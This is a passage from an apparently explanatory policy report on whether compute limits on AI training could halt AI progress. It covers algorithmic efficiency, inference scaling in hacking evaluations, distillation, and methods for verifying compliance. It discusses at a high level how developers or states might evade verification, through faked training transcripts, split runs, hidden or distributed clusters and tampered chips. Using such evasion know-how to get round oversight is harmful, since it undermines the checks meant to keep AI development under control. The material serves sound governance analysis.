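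Under such a limit, the leading developers would also lose much of their advantage over others who could afford a training run of the permitted size. More developers would be close to the frontier, which would make any later agreement among them harder to negotiate.

### Do runs under a limit gain as much as large ones?

The formula assumes that an improvement saves the same share of compute at every scale, which is often false. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes innovations that did little for small models, or made them worse, but helped large models a great deal.

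Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran the most thorough test in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took a small modern model, undid its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the change of basic design, gave a gain of only 7.9-fold, whereas the 2024 paper had estimated a gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

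Scale explains much of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of various sizes using the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models today, and the LSTM, which it replaced after 2017. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and about a 29th to reach a harder one. If that trend continued up to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, the transformer would need about a 350th. The researchers attribute 88% of the progress they could account for, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to the Chinchilla paper's advice on balancing model size against data, both of which help larger runs more.

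If this is right, a good part of the measured gain came from using a few old inventions at ever larger scale. A fixed limit would stop the scale from rising. That part of the gain would also stop, so the limit would last longer than the table suggests.

However, the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the conclusion depends on extending their trend by about five orders of magnitude. Proposed limits of 10^24 FLOP and above are even further from the scale of the experiments. These limits are small only compared with the frontier, and a developer working at 10^24 FLOP already gets most of the transformer's benefit.

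Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), looked at progress at a fixed model size. In a public contest, programmers try to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. Compared with GPT-2-style training in 2019, efficiency has improved about 1.6-fold a year with the data held fixed, or 2.2-fold with better data. At those rates, a hundredfold drop in the compute needed would take roughly ten and six years, respectively. Even very small runs keep getting more efficient, but much more slowly than the headline rates.

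In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks the correction is minor for the figures that AI companies use internally. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP one year and 3 × 10^25 the next, and the newer model matches what the old methods would have achieved with 10^26. The company would report a gain of about 3.3-fold. At the old size, the new methods might match only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP of the old ones, a gain of 2.5-fold. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the bias stays small when a company compares models a year apart. With the smaller gain, the formula gives 5 years for a hundredfold drop in required compute, instead of 3.8.

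Davidson is guessing about how companies measure progress and asks them to publish the data. The argument also doesn't justify the 2024 estimate, which covers eleven years in which training runs grew enormously.

Better data may matter more than either side of this debate allows. Ho points out in Epoch AI's review that a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet the two designs are not very different, and Ho suspects that most of the gain came from filtering data, writing synthetic data and distilling larger models. Scale-dependent algorithms also cannot easily explain why capabilities rose over the year before the review with little growth in training compute. Anthropic later disclosed that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, which also suggests that better data matters. A compute limit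 would do little to stop developers from improving their data.

### Would a halt slow the research?

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a halt might slow algorithmic progress as well as training. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a standard economic model of research, in which *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the compute spent on experiments:

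growth rate of *A* ∝ *E*^λ / *A*^β

Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, which is why *A* appears in the denominator. Efficiency has grown at a steady rate because *E* has grown too. If *E* stopped growing, progress would slow.

How much efficiency gains slowed would depend on β. Suppose efficiency is improving threefold a year when experimental compute is frozen. A hundredfold gain would take 4.2 years if that pace continued, but about 16 years with β = 0.5 and about 90 with β = 1. These values of β are only examples, and the model leaves out the number and skill of researchers. But they show that the lifetime of a limit could depend heavily on whether the halt also covers experiments.

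A limit on single runs would not cover small experiments, and a company might even speed up its research by using the spare compute for more of them. But it could not check its ideas at full scale. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good in small tests and disappoint in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues add that ideas can also look poor in small tests and do well in large ones, so researchers confined to small runs might discard the best ideas.

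DeepSeek's record suggests that a shortage of chips does not stop research into better algorithms. Export controls restricted the company's access to advanced chips, yet it trained V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours. However, it could study methods that companies with more chips had already tested.

AI systems that do research could have the opposite effect. *The Closing Window* warns that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress through inference alone, which a limit on training would not restrict. There are early signs of AI assistance in software work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in spring 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. This measures programming, though, not improvements in training methods.

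Ho expects compute shortages to prevent the most extreme acceleration but gives a 15% chance that efficiency will improve around 100,000-fold in a single year. At that pace, a hundredfold margin in a fixed limit would be used up in less than five months.

### Restricting research as well as compute

A government can make a limit last longer by setting it lower or by slowing the improvement in algorithms. The formula shows why MIRI wants both. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, cutting the limit to a tenth makes it last only 1.3 years longer. If restrictions on research reduced the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, a hundredfold margin would last 11 years instead of 2.6.

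*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett at MIRI, adds that algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse. A government can switch off chips or move them to a monitored site, but it cannot make people forget a published method.

Restrictions on research would be hard to enforce, for reasons Barnett mostly accepts. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Governments that keep inspectors out of military data centres would probably keep them out of secret research programmes too, and a country with no such programme would struggle to prove it. But so few people can advance the frontier that rivals might notice if the best of them disappeared into secret work, which would make enforcement easier until AI systems could do the research.

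Participants in the speed contest that Gundlach studied have cut training time about 30-fold since 2024, using eight chips. MIRI's treaty would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored, and the runs are far too small to need approval. Some of the participants' techniques don't work on larger models, but inspectors could hardly prevent people from looking for ones that do, and could only try to stop others from using the results in large runs.

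If Ho is right that most gains come from data, the ban becomes harder to draw up. A ban on new algorithms alone would miss most of the gains, and one that also covered data would affect the everyday work of any company that filters text or writes training examples. The scale-dependence findings also weaken the case for a ban, because a strict enough limit on compute would slow algorithmic progress by itself.

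How much a halt needs such restrictions on research depends on how long it must last and how far the limit is below the dangerous amount of compute. Barnett thinks governments would need some of them to restrain AI for more than a few months. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, his estimate is about right for a limit set at a third of the dangerous amount, which would last seven months. A limit set at a hundredth of that amount would last two and a half years without any restrictions on research.

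Even a fairly successful ban would not keep a fixed limit safe for the decades that MIRI has in mind. A gain of 1.5-fold a year compounds to about 3,300-fold over 20 years. To hold capability at its starting level, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 3 × 10^20, which a single H100 at 40% of peak speed could perform in nine days.

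## What does a limit on training miss when running a model for longer makes it more capable?

Better algorithms reduce the training needed to reach a given capability. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by using more compute each time they run it, which a limit on training does not restrict. The gains are largest where a model can check its own work, as in programming and hacking. A small cluster can handle a single very demanding task, but serving millions of people this way takes as much compute as a large training run.

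### Ways to spend more compute on a task

The simplest way to make a model more capable without further training is to let it reason for longer, so that it can find a mistake and try again. The cost rises with the number of tokens. When a task involves more text than the model can take in at once, software can replace the earlier work with a summary so that the model can continue.

A user can also run the model many times and choose the best result. If each attempt has probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time would almost certainly solve it in 100 independent attempts. In practice, attempts often share the same mistakes, and someone still has to pick out the right answer, which is easy for code that can be tested but much harder for medical advice.

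Teams of agents combine both methods. An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running programs, and uses the results to decide what to do next. One copy can divide a large job among others that work in parallel, and more copies can check the results.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares longer sessions with separate ones, using four agent systems and budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving as the budget grew, but once a session passed a certain length, starting a new one helped more than extending it.

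### How much does extra inference help?

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models much more inference compute than testers normally allow. Most of the team works at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Each model made ten attempts at every task, with no limit on the number of answers it could submit. In half of the attempts, the software showed the model whether each answer was right.

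| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Extended budget, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

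The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. Scores on the two programming benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, the score hardly changed even with hundreds of times more tokens.

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Resubmitting answers added 25 points when the software indicated whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it did not. Even the 9-point gain overstates the models' ability, because the researchers gave credit if any submission was correct, whether or not the model could identify which one.

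Some of the largest gains were in hacking. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of the longest hacking tasks a model can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14.

Part of that increase occurs because a small token budget stops an agent before it can finish a long task. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending more relative to the cost of human labour. An agent that spends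 ten times as much on a task ten times as long does not meet that definition.

In Epoch AI and METR's MirrorCode test, for example, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that Claude Opus 4.7 finished one task in 14 hours for $251, and that a person would have needed an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The model used a lot of compute but cost far less than a programmer. Redwood Research's distinction matters for forecasting the price of AI labour but less for preventing harm, because a model that can finish a 14-hour cyberattack is more dangerous than one that must stop after two hours, whatever the reason for the difference.

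### Can extra inference make up for less training?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks it can, at least in part. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, starts from earlier research in which ten times more inference compute often improved performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb:

log₁₀(equivalent pretraining compute) = log₁₀(actual pretraining compute) + 0.7 × log₁₀(increase in inference compute)

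If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the most that MIRI's treaty would allow, runs with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the rule puts its equivalent training compute at 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. The range in the earlier research gives about 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP. A limit on training would count only the original 10^24 FLOP, although the model might match one trained with about a thousand times as much.

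A developer who stays just under a limit needs much less inference compute to make up the difference. By the same rule, about 27 times the inference compute makes up for a tenfold difference in training compute.

Some later evidence supports the general idea. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which smaller models that used their inference compute well beat larger ones on difficult reasoning problems. Ord's *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* splits the improvement from reinforcement learning on a set of hard mathematics problems into two parts. The score rose by 6 points with answers of the same length, and by another 28 when the model could reason for up to 30 times as long.

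Ord's main qualification is that many methods plateau, after which more compute adds nothing. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its normal compute might waste most of it. Partly for this reason, Ord softened the conclusion during 2025. The first version of the argument warned that inference scaling could break governance by compute thresholds, but *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) concludes that it "complicates" such thresholds and that the most capable models will probably still have had a lot of training.

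Research in 2026 found that models keep improving at some hacking tasks when they run for longer. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated networks and found no plateau in performance as they used more tokens. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator. McFadyen and colleagues compared ten models on shorter hacking tasks and found that all of them were still improving at 50 million tokens.

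*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents still stop improving, or get worse, beyond a point that depends on the model and the subject. Sometimes an agent solved a problem in a short run but failed it in a longer one, because the accumulated text interfered with its reasoning.

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found a limit to the gains from extra tokens in work closer to AI research, where agents tried to improve other models through post-training. Extra tokens helped on the easier tests, but on harder ones the agents used them to refine their initial strategy instead of looking for a better one.

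Even where performance keeps rising, it usually rises with the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the last. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord points out that making more attempts can produce the same pattern. A steady climb on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis is therefore weak evidence that a model is reasoning better.

None of these experiments directly tests Ord's example, which would require comparing a small model on a huge budget with a much larger model on an ordinary one. The closest evidence suggests that the small model would do worse. On AISI's simulated corporate network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early, apparently because it lacked the necessary ability, while Claude Mythos Preview completed most of the attack. Newer models also generally gain more from a large budget than older ones. Extra inference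 therefore seems to build on the ability gained in training more than it substitutes for training.

With current methods, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP seems unlikely to match one trained with 10^27 FLOP on all tasks. It is much more plausible that a model just below a limit could match one several times larger on work that it can check.

### A few uses or millions

Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters on each token. At two operations per parameter, writing a token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP, and a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP. An answer that uses 10,000 times as much compute takes 2 × 10^18 FLOP. The table compares a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest MIRI would leave unmonitored, with a cluster of 100,000, assuming both run at 40% of peak speed.

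| High-effort answers | Total FLOP | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10^18 | 5 minutes | Under a second |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10^21 | 4 days | 50 seconds |
| 100 million | 2 × 10^26 | 1,000 years | 58 days |

Real clusters would take longer, because chips often run well below that speed when generating text, and a single chain of reasoning cannot use 100,000 chips at once. These corrections hardly matter because the difference in scale is so large. One hundred million high-effort answers use as much compute as a large training run, while a small group that needs only a few hundred answers could get them in a day or two.

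The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that one MirrorCode run, on one of the largest tasks, cost $2,600. Epoch AI now allows up to 10 billion tokens per attempt. Using the full limit with the hypothetical model above would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifth of the compute of the largest training run that MIRI would permit without approval.

How much a training limit misses depends on the kind of harm. Someone looking for a way to make a chemical or biological weapon may need only a few good answers, and Ord notes that inference scaling increases the number of models that can supply them. Replacing a large workforce, however, requires running many copies of a model at once. If each copy uses 100 times the compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many, so inference scaling would reduce the immediate economic effect of a powerful new model.

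Automated AI research falls in between. Suppose that an hour of skilled work takes 5 million tokens, in line with AISI's finding, and that 10,000 agents each do eight hours of such work a day. With the same hypothetical model, they would use 8 × 10^22 FLOP a day, which would occupy about 2,300 H100s. Inspectors watching large clusters could find that many chips, but the expense would be small for a leading company.

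### Turning inference back into training

A developer can also make the gains from inference permanent. It runs a model with a large inference budget, keeps the best answers and trains a new model to give them without the long reasoning. It then repeats the process with the new model. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification.

In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The program chose moves by searching through thousands of possible continuations, and DeepMind then trained its underlying network to predict what the search would choose. After 40 days the program had a rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network reached 3,055, about the level of a professional.

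Go has clear rules and a definite winner, which makes good answers easy to recognise. Ord thinks the cycle might also work for language models, most plausibly in mathematics and programming, but says nobody had visibly succeeded with it by October 2025. The cycle might stall after a few rounds or need ever larger models.

Counting the compute used to generate training data towards the training total, as the European Commission does when the data is private, would restrict this cycle, especially for developers who use the most inference to improve their data. Under MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training an existing model, the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model could use about 170 billion tokens of new data if only the training counts. If generation counts too, the figure falls to 38 billion when the developer keeps one answer in ten, and to 500 million when it keeps one in a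 thousand.

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, define training compute more broadly, as every computation that could have changed the model's output, including the training of any larger model that supplied data. Compute used to produce that data would be left out only if a person had significantly changed the material. If a company saved its answers to customers and later trained on them, the compute used to produce those answers would count. But taken literally, the definition would also include the compute behind every AI-written web page in the training data, which nobody could trace.

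### Rules for running models

Counting data does nothing to limit a finished model that people run for longer. Aguirre therefore proposes a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed of running a model, alongside a limit of 10^27 FLOP on training. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements and find only one other with a strict speed cap, Miotti's, which is 10^19 FLOP/s.

A speed of 10^20 FLOP/s, about the peak of 100,000 H100s, would be enough to run 10 million copies of the hypothetical model, each writing 50 tokens a second. If a cap at that speed covers all copies together, it limits the size of an AI workforce, though at a very high level. If it covers each conversation separately, it would almost never apply. In both cases, a patient user could get the same high-effort answer at a lower speed, since 16 H100s need only five minutes to produce it. A speed cap is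 better suited to stopping a vast number of copies, or one system that thinks extremely fast, than to stopping a few dangerous uses.

*Keep the Future Human* also proposes metered licences, which would control total use. A chip would perform a set amount of inference and then stop until it received new permission. The meter could cut off a dangerous model, but it would need secure hardware and someone to decide which uses qualify for renewal.

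Ord considers a two-part threshold instead, which would cover any model above 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, and also models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, if post-training had prepared them to use a lot of inference. Ord worries about the added complexity. Using the rule to trigger a halt would create another problem. Developers now routinely train their models to reason at length, so the lower figure would in effect become the limit for nearly everyone. Adding inference compute directly to the threshold would be harder still, because the total would also depend on how people used the model.

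*Beyond Training*, by Samar Ansari, is the widest survey of other options. It rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference. Some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all count the tokens in each request, and providers limit how fast each customer can use a model. Measuring the electricity used by individual requests is still speculative. The ratings are one person's judgement, although a second rater checked seven of them and agreed on five.

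These tools exist mainly for billing and ordinary security, and they work only when the company running the model cooperates. Ansari finds none of them adequate against a capable state running its own models. A customer could spread a large job across several accounts. Flagging every job above 10 million tokens would produce many false alarms from ordinary programming unless someone also looked at what the model was doing.

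Open-weight models are a bigger gap, because people can run them on their own chips without a provider to count tokens or refuse requests. MIRI's treaty would leave existing open-weight models in use, and Scher and colleagues accept that controlling inference would take more invasive measures than controlling training. At the speeds assumed above, one unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could produce about 270 high-effort answers a day.

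## Can outsiders verify that a training run stayed below the limit?

Outsiders can't yet verify that a training run stayed below the limit if the developer or its government is determined to cheat. Inspectors with enough access could already make it hard for a company to hide a very large run in a known data centre. But they have no proven way to measure a run's compute without trusting the developer, and they can't be sure they know about every cluster. Both problems get worse as the limit falls.

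### What inspectors have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the task into four parts. Inspectors must confirm that:

- the developer described its declared training runs accurately
- those runs obeyed the rule
- known data centres did no other large-scale work
- nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips

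The second part is simple for a compute limit, because once inspectors trust the description of a run, they can calculate its FLOP. The last two parts are harder because they require proof that something did not happen. A cheat will look for the weakest of the four checks, so the system is about as good as that check.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors first need to know who owns the chips and where they are. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an international directory of chip owners. Monitors would count chips at the factory and follow them through packaging and delivery to the final owner. If any went missing, the last holder would be responsible. Inspectors would later check the serial numbers of randomly chosen chips to make sure the owner had not secretly sold them.

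Tracking should work for new chips because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that three firms make the fast memory they need, and that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. They think governments could track production with today's methods, or stop it if tracking failed. A factory for frontier chips would currently be too large and complex to build in secret.

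Chips that companies have already bought are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. It linked only 15% of the total to particular buildings, but that project covered only large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave something like a million chips unaccounted for. The largest possible hidden cluster would then have roughly a million chips, though one group is unlikely to have them all. A million H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform 10^26 operations in three days.

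### Checking declared training

Knowing where a chip is doesn't tell inspectors what it did. Shavit's method for finding out has four steps:

1. At random moments, software built into the chip copies the piece of the model in its memory. It also stores a hash of the copy, a short code that in practice only that copy could produce.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the settings, the data in order and regular copies of the whole model.
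3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. For each hash they find, the developer must supply a transcript that leads to the matching piece of the model.
4. Inspectors repeat a few short stretches of the training, from one saved copy of the model to the next, and compare the results.

Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original. Tiny hardware errors build up, so the results never match exactly and inspectors have to accept a close match. To protect trade secrets, they would do this work on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

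Developers could cheat on a compute limit by reporting one long run as several short ones, each beginning where the last ended. Shavit would prevent this by making developers generate each run's starting parameters from a short number called a seed. Inspectors could then use the seed to confirm that the run had started from scratch.

The fourth step is the least reliable. Researchers have fooled earlier versions with fake transcripts, and nobody has proved that any version is secure. A government that wanted to hide a run might use more compute to fake a transcript than it used for the original training. Inspectors could make faking riskier by keeping some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. There is also no dependable way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing on a chip, such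 as climate modelling. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips at first, and inspectors could confirm compliance only for the rest.

Timing matters more for a halt than for a reporting rule. In Shavit's example, inspectors aim to catch a run within 30 days of its end, when the developer would already have the model and could have copied it. They could catch runs earlier by searching for any run above a fraction of the limit, but they would have to examine more chips.

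### Finding undeclared work at known sites

Baker and colleagues describe chips that could, in principle, sign a certificate for each job they ran, or stop working without a current licence. Records made inside the chip would give inspectors the most complete view of what it did.

However, a chip's owner can take their time attacking it, and chip security has a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion. Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose Compute Pause Button relies partly on limits built into chips, accept that not all of these mechanisms are ready. Shavit proposes having inspectors look for physical damage, since most hardware attacks would leave marks.

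The alternative is to monitor chips from outside. Network taps would record the data that passes between chips, and sensors would measure signs of activity such as power use. Inspectors would add up the declared work and check whether it accounted for everything the chips had done. Companies could fit many of these devices to existing clusters, but the most thorough taps would need redesigned networking equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a whole cluster and the outside world. Inspectors would still need other tests to determine whether the activity broke a rule.

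Power readings are promising but unproven. In simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), they detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no effort to hide. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) treats it as an open question how tightly power readings can limit hidden work.

Any method that estimates compute from outside has a margin of error. Suppose inspectors can account for 95% of the work done by 100,000 H100s. The remaining 5% is the work of 5,000 chips, which at 40% of peak speed could perform 10^24 operations in six days, 10^25 in two months and 10^26 in about 19 months. The same method might therefore be good enough to enforce a limit of 10^26 but almost useless for a limit of 10^24.

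Inspectors can check that a data centre is switched off much more easily than they can check that a training run stayed below a limit. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the fallback when other checks leave doubt, because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one place. Inspectors need the harder methods mainly because most proposals would let people keep using existing models. A stricter halt would be easier to verify, but it would end services people already rely on.

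### Inspectors and whistleblowers

The methods available today depend mostly on people. Training a frontier model takes a large team. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees could see some of what their company had declared, meet inspectors regularly in private and be rewarded for reporting violations. Inspectors could also interview staff and compare their accounts, and governments could continue to spy on each other.

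AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments could begin "Whole-Lab Inspection" now. Inspectors would work beside lab staff, read the companies' computer logs, question employees and examine the hardware. The article compares hiding an unapproved run from the inspectors to taking off from an airport without the air-traffic controller noticing.

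Whistleblowers could plausibly expose a violation at a company whose own government wants the truth. But a government that ran a secret project itself could choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely. As AI takes over more of the research, such a project would also need fewer people, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all these methods unclear for similar reasons.

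| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip directory | Who owns the chips | Feasible now for new chips; incomplete for old ones |
| On-site inspectors | What a known laboratory or data centre is doing | Usable now, with the host's consent |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Any violation that enough people know about | Usable now; success rate unknown |
| Re-running samples of training | Whether a declared run is genuine | Still in research; fakes have beaten early versions |
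| Network taps and power sensors | Whether a known site did large undeclared work | In development |
| Security features in chips | What each chip ran | Partly available, but not secure against a hostile state |

Baker and colleagues think all the technical methods could eventually work, and that several together would be much harder to beat than one. They also warn that governments could misuse the equipment to steal secrets or gather power. They propose safeguards such as designs that both sides inspect and devices that can send out only a little information.

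Some preparation could begin before any treaty. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The following month, the think tank IFP recommended that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures.

### Why lower limits are harder to check

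A smaller run involves fewer chips, so a random inspection is less likely to find one of them. Suppose a run uses *n* of the world's *C* chips, and each of those has a probability *q* of having saved a piece of the model. One inspection finds evidence with probability *nq*/*C*, and *s* inspections all miss it with probability (1 − *nq*/*C*)^*s*. For a 90% chance of catching the run, inspectors need

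*s* = log(0.1) / log(1 − *nq*/*C*) ≈ 2.3 × *C* / (*nq*)

If the compute limit is ten times lower, inspectors have to examine ten times as many chips, because a run at the limit needs only a tenth as many chips over the same period. Shavit estimated that enforcing a limit of about 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year, assuming ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector did 1,000 inspections a year, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021. By the same formula, a limit of 10^26 would take about 23 inspectors and a limit of 10^24 about 2,300. There are now roughly twice as many chips as Shavit assumed, which would double all three inspector counts if they were as fast as the estimate assumed.

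Major powers could afford even 4,600 inspectors under a treaty. But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, and a lower limit also means that a smaller hidden cluster could exceed it. The next table shows how long a cluster would take to reach each limit at 40% of peak speed, using 16-bit numbers.

| Hidden cluster | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
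| 100 H100s | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month |

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that investigators using satellites and other sources could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100s, but that their chances drop sharply below that size. A limit of 10^26 FLOP is therefore close to the lowest they could enforce against undeclared clusters. To enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP, they would have to find clusters of about 100 chips, which fit in a 12-metre container.

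The figure of 10,000 comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater site with the power of 100,000 H100s is technically possible but only under demanding conditions, mainly because large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance.

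For small clusters, MIRI relies on its rule that countries must register any cluster faster than 16 H100s. MIRI says 16 of these chips would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which corresponds to running them at full speed with 16-bit numbers, or 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, the run would take five years, or two and a half with 8-bit numbers. Faster chips wouldn't shorten it, because MIRI measures clusters by their speed in H100-equivalents, so an owner could keep fewer of them without registering.

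MIRI suggests that somebody might notice a run of unprecedented length. But it admits that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters this small, and that it gave ease of monitoring little weight when it chose its limits. The registration rule would still help by making any larger undeclared cluster illegal, whatever its stated purpose.

A low limit like MIRI's would be hard to enforce exactly, but it partly makes up for this by leaving a margin for error. Inspectors would only have to catch violations large enough to produce a dangerous model. If training such a model takes 10^26 FLOP, a hidden run of 3 × 10^24 would break MIRI's rule without creating the danger the rule is meant to prevent. If the limit were 10^26 itself, any violation that inspectors missed could be dangerous.

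Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand H100s running for 90 days at 40% of peak speed would perform about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, 15 times MIRI's limit of 10^24. Baker and colleagues' cautious optimism about verification therefore applies much better to limits around 10^25 and above than to MIRI's.

### Training across distant sites

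All these cluster sizes assume that the chips are in one place. Chips constantly exchange updates during training, so developers have usually put them close together for speed. Newer methods need less communication. Baker and colleagues described in 2025 the "growing success" of training spread over many smaller clusters, and Koopmanschap and Barten list low-bandwidth training among the trends that make a compute limit harder to maintain.

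A hundred unregistered clusters of 16 H100s each could together reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days if distance didn't slow them down, though in practice it would. Each site would be too small for the usual detection methods to find, so a rule that applied only to chips in the same building would miss the run. Baker and colleagues avoid this gap by treating all the chips that one organisation controls as a single cluster, wherever they are.

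Spreading chips out does not reduce the number needed, so a good chip directory would still show that 1,600 were missing. It may also mean that more people know about the project. Consumer graphics cards would be harder to track, because the proposed directories cover only specialised AI chips. Shavit said in 2023 that training on ordinary hardware was much less efficient, and rejected monitoring people's personal computers as unethical. If such training became practical at large scale, Baker and colleagues' approach would have to rely mainly on whistleblowers and other human sources.

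Some proposals would slow the connections between servers so that a data centre could run models but not train them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that current prototypes would probably fail. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes into the model's attempts at tasks, which require little communication between servers. The more developers rely on this kind of training, the less inspectors can learn from how chips are connected.

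### Would a modest hidden cluster be enough?

Anthropic's disclosure about 10^26 FLOP made hidden clusters look more dangerous, because 10,000 H100s could train most of the company's 2026 models within ten months, and that is about the smallest cluster investigators can usually find. The LessWrong user backslashN wondered whether unmonitored chips might already be enough for dangerous systems, or soon would be. Another user, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects would be easier than *AI 2040: Plan A* had assumed, and that a pause could not last as long as that plan intended.

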